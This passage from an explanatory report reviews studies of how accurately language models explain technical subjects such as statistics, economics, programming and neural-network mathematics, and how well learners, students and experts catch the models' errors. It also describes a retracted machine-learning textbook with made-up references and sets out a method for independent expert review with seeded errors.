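where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the grades spread, and 1.645 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence in one direction. The key gives 6. That is correct if all five grades are equally common, which makes σ about 0.28. But the variance is largest when almost all the grades sit at the two extremes. In that case σ is close to 0.4 and N is 11, which is not one of the options. A model that did this calculation properly would have to abandon it and guess what the author meant.

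Pricope also asked the models for their reasoning and found that a correct choice sometimes came with a bad argument. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes picked a number because it looked about the right size. Pricope doesn't report how often this happened.

Another sample question shows how easily it can. It asks whether the gradient that passes back through a tanh activation is always smaller than or equal to the gradient that arrives. The answer is "true", because backpropagation multiplies the arriving gradient by the slope of tanh, which is 1 − tanh²(z) and never exceeds 1. A model could also choose "true" because tanh's outputs lie between −1 and 1. That argument confuses a function's value with its slope. The outputs of sin(10z) also lie between −1 and 1, but its slope reaches 10. (A third sample question concerns weight decay and L2 regularization, the pair that ChatGPT treated as the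 same in Raschka's test.)

The benchmark has only 100 questions, so a score of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, and o1's lead over the other models could be luck. One person wrote the questions and rated their difficulty. The scores come from a single full run, and a second run was used only to check the order of the top models. Pricope expected the benchmark to stay useful for at least a year and noted that o1's successor, o3, was already improving on it.

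### What newer tests measure

Most newer tests have models do machine learning instead of explaining it. *MLExpert* (2026) uses 22 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictor, and counts the medals each model would have won. In the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI assessed the model's ability to do AI research with tests that included a larger set of Kaggle competitions and PaperBench, in which models try to reproduce published research.

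Tests of data analysis are a little closer to the subject, but old and new models now score about the same on some of them. In *DSGym* (2026), GPT-5.1 answered 60% of the questions correctly on one benchmark and 90% on another, while the older GPT-4o scored 60% and 92%. But on the hard part of a third benchmark, GPT-4o scored 7%, GPT-5.1 scored 13% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 37%. The similar scores on the first two benchmarks may therefore be due to a limit in the benchmarks, such as unclear questions, rather than a lack of progress.

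*FormalML* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test for derivations. It tested models on filling 4,937 gaps taken from machine-checked proofs in optimization and probability, two foundations of machine-learning theory. The models of that time still had clear limits in accuracy and efficiency. Filling such a gap requires a valid proof step in a formal language, which is a different skill from writing a derivation that a student can follow.

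No published study seems to have graded current models' explanations of convolution, pooling or backpropagation line by line. There also seem to be no 2026 scores for explanations of neural networks in general. The closest figure is the 97.6% for GPT-4o, which several generations of newer models have since replaced.

### Research mathematics and everyday explanations

Models now do mathematics much harder than anything in these exams. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for research in theoretical computer science, reports that Anthropic's models have found counterexamples to long-standing conjectures, and that there is a significant gap between what the best systems achieve in research and what standard benchmarks can measure. One such counterexample, found with Anthropic's model Fable, disproved the Jacobian conjecture in algebra for three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted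 in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

This record makes the old error rates useless as estimates for the best current models. GPT-3 and ChatGPT lost marks on short calculations with convolutional layers, and ChatGPT 4 couldn't reliably compute a sensitivity from a small table. Finding a counterexample in advanced algebra requires getting much longer calculations right than these.

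A model that makes research discoveries may still make errors in its explanations, and its error rate can't be inferred from those discoveries. Research results are made public because they succeeded, and the reports rarely count the failed attempts. Tao also noted that the Jacobian counterexample is extremely quick to verify, so a system could propose and discard many wrong candidates before finding the right one. Someone who asks how pooling works usually gets a single reply that nobody has checked. Finding a counterexample also doesn't test whether a model keeps to the learner's notation or mentions that a formula holds only for a stride of 1.

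Many everyday explanations also come from smaller or cheaper models than the ones that make discoveries, and the difference in accuracy can be large. In the Dublin exams, the free ChatGPT 3.5 lost 16% of the closed-book marks, and the paid ChatGPT 4 lost 2%. More recent work shows that small models still make frequent mistakes in basic mathematics. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026) describes a small model trained on 2,588 exchanges between students and instructors in a calculus course. The model answered 75.3% of 150 representative questions correctly, even though its training closely matched the course.

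*Small Language Models for Curriculum-based Guidance* (2025) tested several small models on 50 questions about linear algebra and statistics, including one on how the span of a set of vectors relates to feature spaces in machine learning. On average, the models gave made-up or false information in 37% of cases. When a search program first supplied them with relevant course material, the rate fell to zero, though 50 questions from one course can't show that the same would happen elsewhere. GPT-4o also had the lecturer's slides and transcript when it reached 97.6%, so the supplied material may have contributed as much to both results as the models did.

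## What have studies of other technical subjects found?

A model can make mistakes even when it is given the correct answer. The best evidence comes from statistics teaching, where GPT-4 only had to comment on students' work using an instructor's solutions. Studies of economics, algebra, engineering and programming add evidence about what makes errors more likely. All of this is indirect evidence about how accurately models explain neural networks, and much of it comes from older models.

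### Feedback on a statistics exam

In January 2024, 70 students at the University of Munich took a mock exam in introductory statistics on an online platform. For each exercise, the platform sent GPT-4 the task, the instructor's solution, the marking guide and the student's answer, and the model wrote feedback. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* reported the results in November 2025, but the model was a June 2023 version. Two of the researchers checked all 2,389 pieces of feedback and found errors in 167 of them (7%).

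Of these 167 pieces of feedback, 137 were on wrong student answers. The paper's counts give an error rate of about 11% for feedback on wrong answers and under 3% for feedback on right ones. The model could mostly repeat the instructor's solution when confirming a right answer, but explaining a wrong one also required it to work out what the student had done.

The errors were concentrated in a few exercises. Of the 38 exercises, 13 produced no faulty feedback and two produced more than 30 faulty pieces each. One asked for quartiles, the values that mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the data. The previous exercise had introduced a new table, but in 34 pieces of feedback the model used the old one. In the other, a variable recorded whether a household had children (1) or not (0), but in 30 pieces the model treated it as the number of children. Under that reading, the regression coefficient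 would give the effect of each additional child, when it actually compares households with and without children.

Another 14 pieces had a formula that didn't match its explanation. The exercise asked for the chi-square statistic, which measures how far the counts in a table are from those expected if the rows and columns were unrelated. The usual method calculates an expected count for every cell, then adds up (observed − expected)²/expected. The instructor's solution used a shortcut that skips the expected counts. GPT-4 printed the shortcut but explained the usual method.

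Both methods are correct, and they agree on a constructed table with rows (10, 20) and (30, 40). One shortcut for two-by-two tables multiplies the total, 100, by the square of 10 × 40 − 20 × 30, then divides by the product of the row and column totals, giving 4,000,000/5,040,000, or 0.79. The usual method starts from expected counts of 12, 18, 28 and 42 and also gives 0.79. But a student looking for those expected counts in the shortcut formula wouldn't find them.

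Among the less common errors, ten pieces of feedback rejected a correct answer of 0.3021 euros because the instructor's solution gave 30 cents. Eight others gave misleading explanations that confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with variables whose categories have none.

The 7% depends on how the authors looked for errors and what they counted as one. One author read all the feedback, and the other checked only what the first had flagged, so nobody measured how many errors the first reader missed. But they defined errors broadly, counting anything that might confuse a first-semester student, including single wrong words in the model's German.

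### A graduate economics exam

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested whether irrelevant information misleads models. The test used 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer and a worked solution. Akimitsu wrote a second version of each problem, adding a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but did not affect the solution. The models received both versions with and without the request "Provide a complete explanation." Each of 38 models answered all four variants of each problem five times, which gave 45,402 responses after Akimitsu excluded failed calls and cut-off replies. Another model, Grok 4.3, graded most of the responses using the verified answers and worked solutions.

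On the unaltered problems, the models gave the correct final answer 58.7% of the time. The best model reached 83.4% and the weakest 27.4%. The extra passage lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason at length before replying were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell about as much as that of the others.

Akimitsu keeps the problems private so that developers can't train on them, but a similar case is easy to construct for neural networks. Suppose a student asks for the output width of the convolutional layer in the earlier example, which reduces the width from 224 to 112, and mentions that the next layer halves the width by pooling. A model that included the pooling would incorrectly give 56 instead of 112.

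Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points, perhaps because it made some models write out steps they would otherwise have skipped. The models explained 58% of their answers without being asked and 93% when asked. Asking for an explanation didn't noticeably reduce the harm from the extra passage.

When Akimitsu asked for explanations of the unaltered problems, 62.2% of the final answers were correct, but Grok marked the reasoning correct in only 57.9% of responses. About 7% of the responses contained no explanation, and Akimitsu counted them all as incorrect reasoning, which could account for the whole gap. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models reached right answers through bad reasoning.

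The paper's title overstates its finding on confidence. Akimitsu asked the models to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. On average, the models rated the versions with the extra passage 0.18 points easier, although they solved those versions less often. A difference of this size would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the passage had no effect on the ratings. A difficulty rating also differs from confidence in a particular answer.

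The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. On the unaltered problems, the models solved 67% of the quarter they rated easiest, 68% of the next quarter, 59% of the third and 38% of the hardest. The extra passage lowered accuracy most on problems that a model had rated as easy, partly because a model that never solves a problem can't do worse on it. Such cases were three times as common in the hardest quarter as in the easiest. When Akimitsu left them out, the pattern was weaker and could more easily have been due to chance.

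### Algebra tutoring and probability proofs

In *Beyond Final Answers*, Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025) measured final answers and explanations separately. They gave five ChatGPT models 110 college-algebra problems. On average, the models gave the right final answer to 85.5% of the problems, ranging from 74.5% for GPT-4 to 97.3% for GPT-4o. Evaluators then posed as students and asked the models to help without giving the answer. Two reviewers checked these dialogues and found only 56.6% entirely correct.

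Each dialogue contained several replies, and an error in any of them was enough to fail it. If a dialogue had ten replies, each with an independent 94.5% chance of being correct, about 57% of dialogues would contain no errors. The models could therefore have produced this result even if their individual replies were very accurate.

The reviewers also scored the dialogues' teaching quality, based on clarity, feedback, support, problem-solving strategies and encouragement. A dialogue needed only 11 points out of 20 to pass, and 90% did. So at least a third of the dialogues passed for teaching quality but contained a mathematical error.

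Graders who give partial credit report much higher scores. In *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems*, Kumar, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested models on eight problems from past exams that doctoral students at Columbia Business School must pass. The problems apply probability to practical questions, such as how a virus spreads or when a queue stays stable. The team graded the full written solutions by hand and gave o1 an average of 94.5 out of 100 and o3-mini 95.75. The models lost marks mostly for leaving out calculations or proof steps.

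However, o1 received full marks on only two of the eight problems, and o3-mini on only three. If only flawless solutions counted, as with the dialogues Gupta and colleagues assessed, o1 would score 25% and o3-mini 38%.

### Other courses and programming questions

In fall 2024, the free version of ChatGPT scored 82.24% on about 115 pieces of coursework from an undergraduate course on aerospace control systems, which keep vehicles such as aircraft stable (Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik, 2025, *The Lazy Student's Dream*). The class averaged 84.99%. ChatGPT did better than the class on exams (89.72% against 84.81%) but much worse on projects (64.34% against 80.99%). Its project reports gave needlessly precise numbers without justifying them and used advanced jargon that hid gaps in its understanding.

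The overall score comes from the most successful way of asking ChatGPT, not from its first reply to a plain question. The team supplied lecture notes and allowed several attempts, and on homework the course software also showed whether each attempt was right.

Gabay, Maoz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures*, tested models from mid-2024 on questions about ways of organising data in a computer. GPT-4o answered 56.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61.5%, while random guessing would give 28%. The models did well on basic topics such as lists but badly on amortized analysis, which averages the time an operation takes over a long sequence of operations, scoring between 34% and 40%. Many of the questions required students to add a short explanation, but the team graded only the models'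 choices. The team also used GPT-4 to translate the questions from Hebrew and checked the translations only briefly, so translation errors may have caused some of the wrong answers.

Asking these models to work step by step made little difference, whereas asking for an explanation helped in the economics exam. This may be because Gabay and colleagues' ordinary prompt already let the models solve each question in full before giving a final choice.

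Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, came closer to grading explanations. They asked nine models 50 conceptual questions, five times each, and graded the replies by hand. The questions came from a course on OCaml, a programming language with relatively few examples online, and covered topics such as proofs by induction and the scope of variables. To reach the top level, a reply had to show deep understanding and a correct strategy, and also be clear and concise. GPT-4o reached it in 58.4% of its replies, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, in 16.8%. A correct but wordy reply could miss the top level, so the other 41.6% of GPT-4o's replies were not necessarily wrong.

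*Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt, 2026) tested more recent models on 170 beginners' questions about Python. An expert wrote a reference answer to each question, and an LLM judge scored other answers from 0 to 5 by how many of the expert's main teaching points they covered. The course's own educators averaged 2.925 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.335. However, the team had tuned the models' instructions on questions from the same course, and the educators had answered under time pressure. The scores also don't measure how often answers were wrong, because a correct answer that took a different approach could miss the expert's points.

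The best-known study of programming answers is now mainly of historical interest. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The researchers checked the answers sentence by sentence, which took about 216 hours, and found incorrect information in 52% of them. One wrong sentence in an otherwise useful answer was enough to count, though Zhang and colleagues describe the result as more than half the answers being incorrect.

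ChatGPT misunderstood the question in 54% of the faulty answers, made a false factual claim in 36%, wrote faulty code in 28% and misused terminology in 12%. Some answers had more than one of these errors. ChatGPT also did worse on obscure topics, making errors in 58% of its answers to the least viewed questions and 45% of its answers to the most viewed.

### Why these percentages cannot be ranked

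Feedback on the statistics exam was free of flagged errors 93% of the time, and algebra tutoring 57% of the time. This doesn't show that models explain statistics better than algebra, because the studies differ in what they counted and what help the models had, as the table shows.

| Study | Result | What it counts | Grader | What the model had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* | 93% | Pieces of feedback with no flagged error | Two authors | Instructor's solution, marking guide and student's answer |
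| Akimitsu | 58.7% | Correct final answers to unaltered problems | Mostly an LLM judge | The problem |
| Gupta and colleagues | 56.6% | Whole dialogues with no error | Two reviewers | The problem and the "student's" messages |
| Kumar and colleagues | 94.5% (o1) | Average marks, with partial credit | The researchers | The problem |
| Puthumanaillam and colleagues | 82.24% | Marks for a whole course | Software for homework, course marking for the rest | Lecture notes and several attempts |
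| Gabay and colleagues | 61.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Correct multiple-choice answers | Answer key | A translated question |
| Zhang and colleagues | 58.4% (GPT-4o) | Replies at the top level, including for clarity | People | The question, sometimes with an example of the format |
| Van Mullem and colleagues | 3.335 out of 5 (Gemini 3 Flash) | Coverage of an expert's teaching points | LLM judge | Student's code, the assignment and failed tests |
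| Kabir and colleagues | 48% | Answers with no error in any sentence | The researchers | The posted question |

The same tutoring dialogues can get very different scores depending on how they are graded. In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) had five small models tutor a simulated student, played by another model, in 2,250 dialogues about common misconceptions in mathematics. The student then tried a new problem. A program that looked for the exact answer counted 42.1% of the dialogues as successful, while an LLM judge that also accepted paraphrases and signs of correct reasoning counted 81.3%. Human graders largely agreed with the judge, though its reliability is a separate question. Neither figure measures how often the tutors' explanations were true.

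### Which findings carry over to neural networks?

Language models seem likely to give formulas that don't match their explanations in any subject with several correct ways to calculate the same thing. In the chi-square exercise, GPT-4 combined one method's formula with another's explanation. A model could just as easily write xWᵀ + b for a layer and then explain how W multiplies a column of inputs, even though the formula takes x as a row.

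Models may also overlook how a question defines its symbols, as GPT-4 did with the variable for children. For example, if a question defines p as the total padding at both ends of a layer's input, a model might still use the familiar formula with 2p and count the padding twice. Stating the definition may not prevent this. The small tutoring models tested by Lee and colleagues did about equally well whether they were given the student's real misconception or a wrong one, so they seem to have made little use of that information.

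Irrelevant details could also mislead a model answering questions about neural networks, since learners often paste in a whole assignment or program with their question. The models Akimitsu tested are recent enough for the result to matter, and earlier experiments cited in the paper found similar drops in accuracy on grade-school arithmetic. But nobody seems to have tested this on explanations of convolution or backpropagation, where the drop could be much larger or smaller.

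Models should explain familiar topics more accurately than obscure ones. This fits the difference that Kabir and colleagues found between popular and unpopular questions. Kumar and colleagues also dropped 104 of their 175 course problems. Most of these were classic results that models already handled very well, probably because the solutions are all over the internet. The standard derivation of backpropagation is just as widely available, so a model's success with it is weak evidence that the model can handle less common material, such as the gradient of a convolution with an unusual stride.

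A model may be more likely to make errors when students ask it to find the mistake in their own derivation than when they ask for a standard explanation. In the statistics exam, errors in feedback were about four times as common when the answer being graded was wrong. However, that result comes from one old model, and many of the errors occurred on a few exercises.

The error rates themselves don't apply to machine-learning mathematics. Most come from old models, and results for OCaml are a poor guide to a subject that most programmers learn in Python. The economics exam tested much newer models, but their average score depends heavily on which problems Akimitsu chose. Success rates on individual unaltered problems ranged from 0.3% to 98.7%, so an easier or harder selection could have given the same models almost any average.

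## Can human readers find the errors?

People who are using a chatbot to learn a subject miss most of its errors, even when they have a textbook. Students who already know the subject and have to judge each solution do much better. Experts find the most errors, but they too overlook whole kinds of error until someone tells them to look for those errors. All this evidence is indirect because it comes from other subjects, such as statistics, physics and computer security. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors people find in explanations of convolution, pooling or backpropagation.

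### Learners with a faulty chatbot

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied 177 college students and adults learning introductory statistics. The team built a chatbot and programmed it to make certain factual errors. Participants worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help at any time. They also had an online textbook and search engines, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), a release from Li's university. Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting problems, and the team paid a small bonus to encourage reports.

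On average, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. This figure measures recall, since the team had seeded the errors. Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, but their practice results suggest that most did not notice. Learners who saw the errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for a group with an error-free chatbot. The study was quasi-experimental, which usually means that assignment to groups was not fully random. The groups may therefore have differed in other ways, though such differences would be hard put to explain a gap of at least 30 points.

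Many learners checked a reply only if it seemed to conflict with what they already knew. This works badly for beginners, who may know too little to notice a conflict. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did. Participants who trusted it less reported its errors more often.

People with little experience of chatbots and people whose first language was not English were less likely to report errors. The drop in practice results was larger for women and for people who knew less statistics. Li suggests that teachers save chatbots for later in a course, when students have learned the basics and are preparing for a test.

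### Shorter replies and warnings

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested shorter replies as one of two changes to the chatbot. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, but did not lead them to consult other sources more often. This makes sense because a reader can find a fallacy in the reply itself, and more easily when the reply is short. A wrong formula, however, may contradict nothing else in the reply. For example, "the bias gradient is the error signal times the input" contains no faulty inference, and a beginner would need another source or a calculation to see that the input doesn't belong in the formula.

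The other change was to make the chatbot always express uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Hedging every reply doesn't help learners tell which ones are wrong, so they can only trust all of them less, including the correct ones. Li and colleagues conclude that expressions of uncertainty need to be more credible, and that learners who turn away from the chatbot need help to stay engaged.

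A general warning can also change how people behave, but such a change doesn't show that they find more errors. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026), 252 seventh-grade pupils in Tokyo practised algebra with a cartoon fox as their tutor. The program told all pupils to read the fox's messages carefully, and told a randomly chosen minority that the fox could make mistakes. The warned pupils asked for about 45% more hints per step, but their own error rate and the time they took did not differ significantly from the others'. The fox never made a mistake, because the researchers had written all its messages in advance, so the experiment can't show whether a warning helps pupils catch one.

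### Can wrong feedback still help?

One trial appears to contradict Li and colleagues' finding of harm. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners, who worked on twelve mathematics problems, to four groups. One group received no feedback, and the others received model-written feedback that contained errors in none, half or all of the cases. Learners whose feedback never contained errors improved significantly more than those who received no feedback, and so did learners whose feedback always contained errors.

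The team's explanation is that learners in the all-wrong group noticed the inaccuracies and thought harder about the problems. These learners did spend more time on the tasks and report more confusion than the group without feedback. Learners also rated the feedback less accurate when it contained more errors, and those who knew more mathematics were better at recognising bad feedback.

People soon notice when a tutor is always wrong, but ordinary chatbots mix a few errors with many correct statements. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time was closer to ordinary use, and it showed no significant advantage over no feedback. The mixed feedback may have helped less, or the trial, with about 63 people in each group, may have been too small to detect its benefit. The learners also answered the same questions before and after the lesson, so the gains don't show how well they would have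 done on new ones.

In Li and colleagues' statistics study, errors hurt practice results more for people who knew less. Steinbach and colleagues found that prior knowledge affected how accurate learners thought the feedback was, but not how much they improved. However, Li and colleagues measured success on practice problems while the chatbot was giving wrong information, whereas Steinbach and colleagues measured improvement from one test to the next.

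### Students asked to judge each solution

Engineering students at Duke University did far better at rejecting wrong solutions. In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) first gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of multiple-choice questions from two standard physics tests, 100 times each. It chose the right option 76% of the time on mechanics and 57% of the time on electricity and magnetism. They then showed four of its solutions, two right and two wrong, to 38 students who had taken or were taking a relevant course. Each solution gave the chosen option and a short justification, and the students had to say whether it was correct without using AI.

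| Question | GPT-5.1's solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 2 | 36 (94.7%) |
| Mechanics 2 | Right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 4 | 34 (89.5%) |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Right | 26 | 12 |

Taking the two wrong solutions together, the students made the correct judgement 70 times out of 76, a recall of 92%. They also rejected right solutions 16 times, so their precision was 70 out of 86, or 81%. (One sentence in the paper has the students doing worse on the wrong solutions than on the right ones, but the counts show the opposite.)

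Precision would be much lower in everyday use, where most solutions are correct. If only 5% of solutions were wrong, students who judged them the same way would reject about four correct solutions for every incorrect one. That may be acceptable if a rejection only leads the student to look something up.

Most students felt very sure of their judgements, whether they were right or wrong. Students who used AI more often scored lower, which Deutsch and Oca describe as worse detection of hallucinations. But the score covers all four solutions, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of correct ones. Frequent users may therefore have scored lower because they rejected more correct solutions, rather than because they missed more errors.

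### Why did the two groups of students differ so much?

The most important difference is probably the task. The Duke students had to give a verdict on every solution, so random guessing would have rejected about half of the wrong ones. The statistics learners were trying to solve problems, and reporting errors was optional, so a learner who never thought about the chatbot's accuracy would have had a recall of zero.

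Readers' knowledge of the subject also matters. The Duke students knew some physics and the tests cover basic concepts, so they could work out an answer themselves and compare it with the option the model had chosen. The statistics learners were meeting the material for the first time. But people who know a subject can still miss errors. According to Deutsch and Oca, participants in Kabir and colleagues' study of ChatGPT's programming answers failed to detect errors in nearly 40% of cases.

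Half of the solutions in the Duke survey were wrong, and students were asked beforehand how well they could detect AI hallucinations. Both may have made them more wary, which would also explain the many false alarms. Only two solutions were wrong, so the 92% could also depend heavily on the choice of questions, and a harder pair might have fooled far more students.

No experiment seems to have given the same explanations to two similar groups and asked only one of them to judge each statement. Such an experiment would show how much of the gap comes from the instruction. The closest evidence comes from experts who read the same answers twice, first freely and then with a checklist.

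### What experts overlook

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested their schema of 20 error patterns with ten scientists and engineers who had not helped to develop it. Each expert chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions about them, which a system built on the small model Mixtral answered. In a two-hour session, the experts first commented freely on the answers, then reviewed them again using a checklist of 34 questions based on the schema. The table shows, for some of the errors, how many of the ten experts noted them in each round.

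| Error | Free comments | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Invented equations or formulas | 2 | Not on the checklist |
| Wrong notation | 1 | 1 |
| Invented page, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

The experts were good at noticing when the model had misunderstood their work, and the checklist helped little with this. Without the checklist, only one expert set out to check the citations, and another noticed a false one by chance because it garbled the expert's own name. With the checklist, eight experts found invented citation details, according to the table, although the text names only five. The checklist seems to explain the increase, but the experts were also reading the answers for a second time, which may have helped by itself.

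Two experts pointed out equations or mathematical relationships that the model had made up. The other eight may have missed some, or the answers they checked may not have contained any. The checklist had no question about invented equations, because this type of error had not come up when the team developed the schema. The study therefore can't show how many more a targeted search would have found.

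These readers were well placed to find errors, since they had written the papers and could look up anything they doubted. A teacher checking an explanation of backpropagation may know the subject just as well but have no single definitive text to compare it with. The experts also found the 34 questions tiring, so a longer checklist might make them less careful.

People who report few errors in a model's work may have overlooked others. In a trial described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors supervised LearnLM, a Google model for teaching, as it drafted mathematics messages for pupils in the UK. They flagged factual errors in only 5 of its 3,617 drafts. One draft included the Chinese word for "triangle" in an English sentence. Another asked whether the pupil was saying that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2, and the tutor changed the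 2 to 3.

Nobody planted errors in these drafts, so we don't know what share of the errors the tutors caught. But even if they caught only 15%, as the statistics learners did, the true number would be about 33, still less than 1% of the drafts. The low rate is therefore fairly convincing for messages of this kind, many of which were probably short prompts or questions. A page of formulas has many more places where an error could go unnoticed.

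### Do experts agree?

Experts who read the same explanation carefully may still disagree about whether it is correct. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models explained how pieces of program code behave, for example whether a program checks that it stays within its own memory. Two reviewers independently rated 420 of these explanations as correct, partly correct, incorrect or hallucinated, then reconsidered their disagreements. After that, they gave the same rating to 349 explanations (83.1%).

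The 83.1% agreement overstates how consistent the reviewers were, because they rated most explanations as correct and would often have agreed by chance. Given how often each reviewer used each rating, chance alone would have produced about 66% agreement. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here kappa is (83.1 − 66)/(100 − 66), or about 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

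Most of the reviewers' agreement was on explanations from the stronger model, GPT-5.4. One reviewer rated 205 of its 210 explanations as fully correct and the other rated 209, so they disagreed on at most six. At least 65 of the 71 disagreements were therefore about explanations from the weaker model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B, on which the reviewers agreed only about 69% of the time.

These disagreements affect the measured accuracy. One reviewer found 58% of the weaker model's explanations fully correct, and the other found 66%. They differed even more on the worst explanations, with one rating 44 as incorrect or hallucinated and the other only 15. A study with a single reviewer could have reported either set of figures, and its readers would not have known how much the results depended on the reviewer. Even high agreement wouldn't prove the ratings right, because both reviewers could miss the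 same error.

### A machine-learning textbook with untraceable references

Publishers can also miss errors. In April 2025, Springer Nature published Madhavan's *Mastering Machine Learning*, an introduction for students and young professionals that covers topics including gradient descent and convolutional networks. Madhavan writes in the first chapter that multiple revisions had minimised the likelihood of errors.

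A researcher received an automatic alert that a Springer Nature book on machine learning had cited him. He found that the cited works did not exist and told Retraction Watch, a news site about problems in published research. Its journalists checked 18 of the book's 46 references. *Springer Nature book on machine learning is full of made-up citations* (2025, AI Incident Database copy) reports that two-thirds of the 18 did not exist or had substantial errors. One reference placed a paper in a journal that had never published it. Another cited a section of the textbook *Deep Learning* that, according to one of the textbook's authors, doesn't seem to exist.

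By late June, the publisher's website had recorded 3,782 accesses to the $169 book, according to Retraction Watch. Springer Nature then investigated and could not verify 25 of the 46 references. It retracted the book, stating that the publisher and the series editor no longer had confidence in its reliability (Retraction Watch, *Springer Nature retracts book with fake citations*).

Made-up references are common in text from language models, but they don't prove that a model wrote this book. Madhavan did not answer when the journalists asked whether he had used one. The retraction notice concerns only the references, and nobody seems to have published a check of the book's formulas.

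The errors that were discovered were easy to confirm, since anyone can search for a title. But they were discovered only because a cited researcher knew he had not written the works, much as one of the NASA experts noticed a mistake in their own name. A wrong sign in a gradient triggers no alert, and it doesn't involve a named person who would recognize the mistake.

Springer Nature described its review process at the time as assessment by an editor and subject experts. But publishers have customarily asked an outside reviewer to read only the proposal and one chapter, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature to start issuing expressions of concern for books* (2026). An expert reviewing this way might never see the chapter with the errors. Springer Nature opened 210 investigations into its books in 2025 and is now reconsidering its review process.

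### How to run a sound expert review

The studies above suggest that reviewers of an explanation of machine-learning mathematics should first write down the conventions, such as whether inputs are rows or columns, whether "convolution" means cross-correlation, and whether the loss is a sum or an average. They should also work from the model's exact output, so that they don't blame the model for symbols that other software damaged.

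Next, someone numbers every formula, step and statement, and the reviewers give each one a verdict. They should mark the correct items too, because a blank could mean that an item is right or that the reviewer skipped it. The next table shows verdicts on a constructed explanation of a layer without an activation function. Here, inputs are columns, the network processes one example at a time, and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to z.

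| Item | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. The layer computes z = Wx + b | Right |
| 2. The gradient for x is Wδ | Formula error: it is Wᵀδ |
| 3. The gradient for W is δxᵀ | Right |
| 4. The gradient for b is δ | Right |
| 5. Each gradient-descent update therefore lowers the loss | False: a large step can raise it |

A reviewer who skimmed this explanation might well miss item 2, because the shapes fit whenever W is square.

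Two reviewers should do all this independently and compare their marks only after both have finished. A second reviewer who rereads only the flagged passages, as in the study of feedback on the Munich statistics exam, can't find what the first one missed. The reviewers should then settle each disagreement with a calculation or a reliable source, and keep the original marks so that others can see how often the reviewers disagreed.

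A third person should also seed some errors before the review and keep a list of them. They should resemble errors a model might make, such as a missing transpose on a square matrix or a sigmoid slope taken at the activation instead of at z. A false sentence with no formula is useful too. The reviewers should know that the text contains seeded errors, but not how many or where. There shouldn't be too many, since readers who expect half the lines to be wrong may start rejecting correct ones, as the Duke students perhaps did.

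### Estimating the errors that both reviewers missed

With two independent reviews, we can estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose that, not counting the seeds, the first reviewer finds 12 real errors and the second finds 10, with 8 on both lists. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different errors.

The second reviewer found 8 of the first reviewer's 12 errors, or two-thirds. If the second reviewer is equally good at finding all the other errors, then the 10 on the second list are two-thirds of the total, which must be 15. In general,

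estimated total = (first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors) / errors in common,

which here is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The reviewers have probably missed one error. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

The estimate is rough with numbers this small. If the lists shared 7 errors instead of 8, the estimate would be about 17, and with 9 it would be about 13. Before making the estimate, the reviewers must remove false alarms and agree on when two marks refer to the same error.

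The method assumes that a reviewer's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other reviewer found it. If both tend to miss the same errors, the estimate is too low. For example, the text might contain 25 errors, 10 of which neither reviewer would ever notice, perhaps because both learned the same false rule as students. The reviewers would still find 12 and 10 errors, with 8 in common, and the formula would still give 15.

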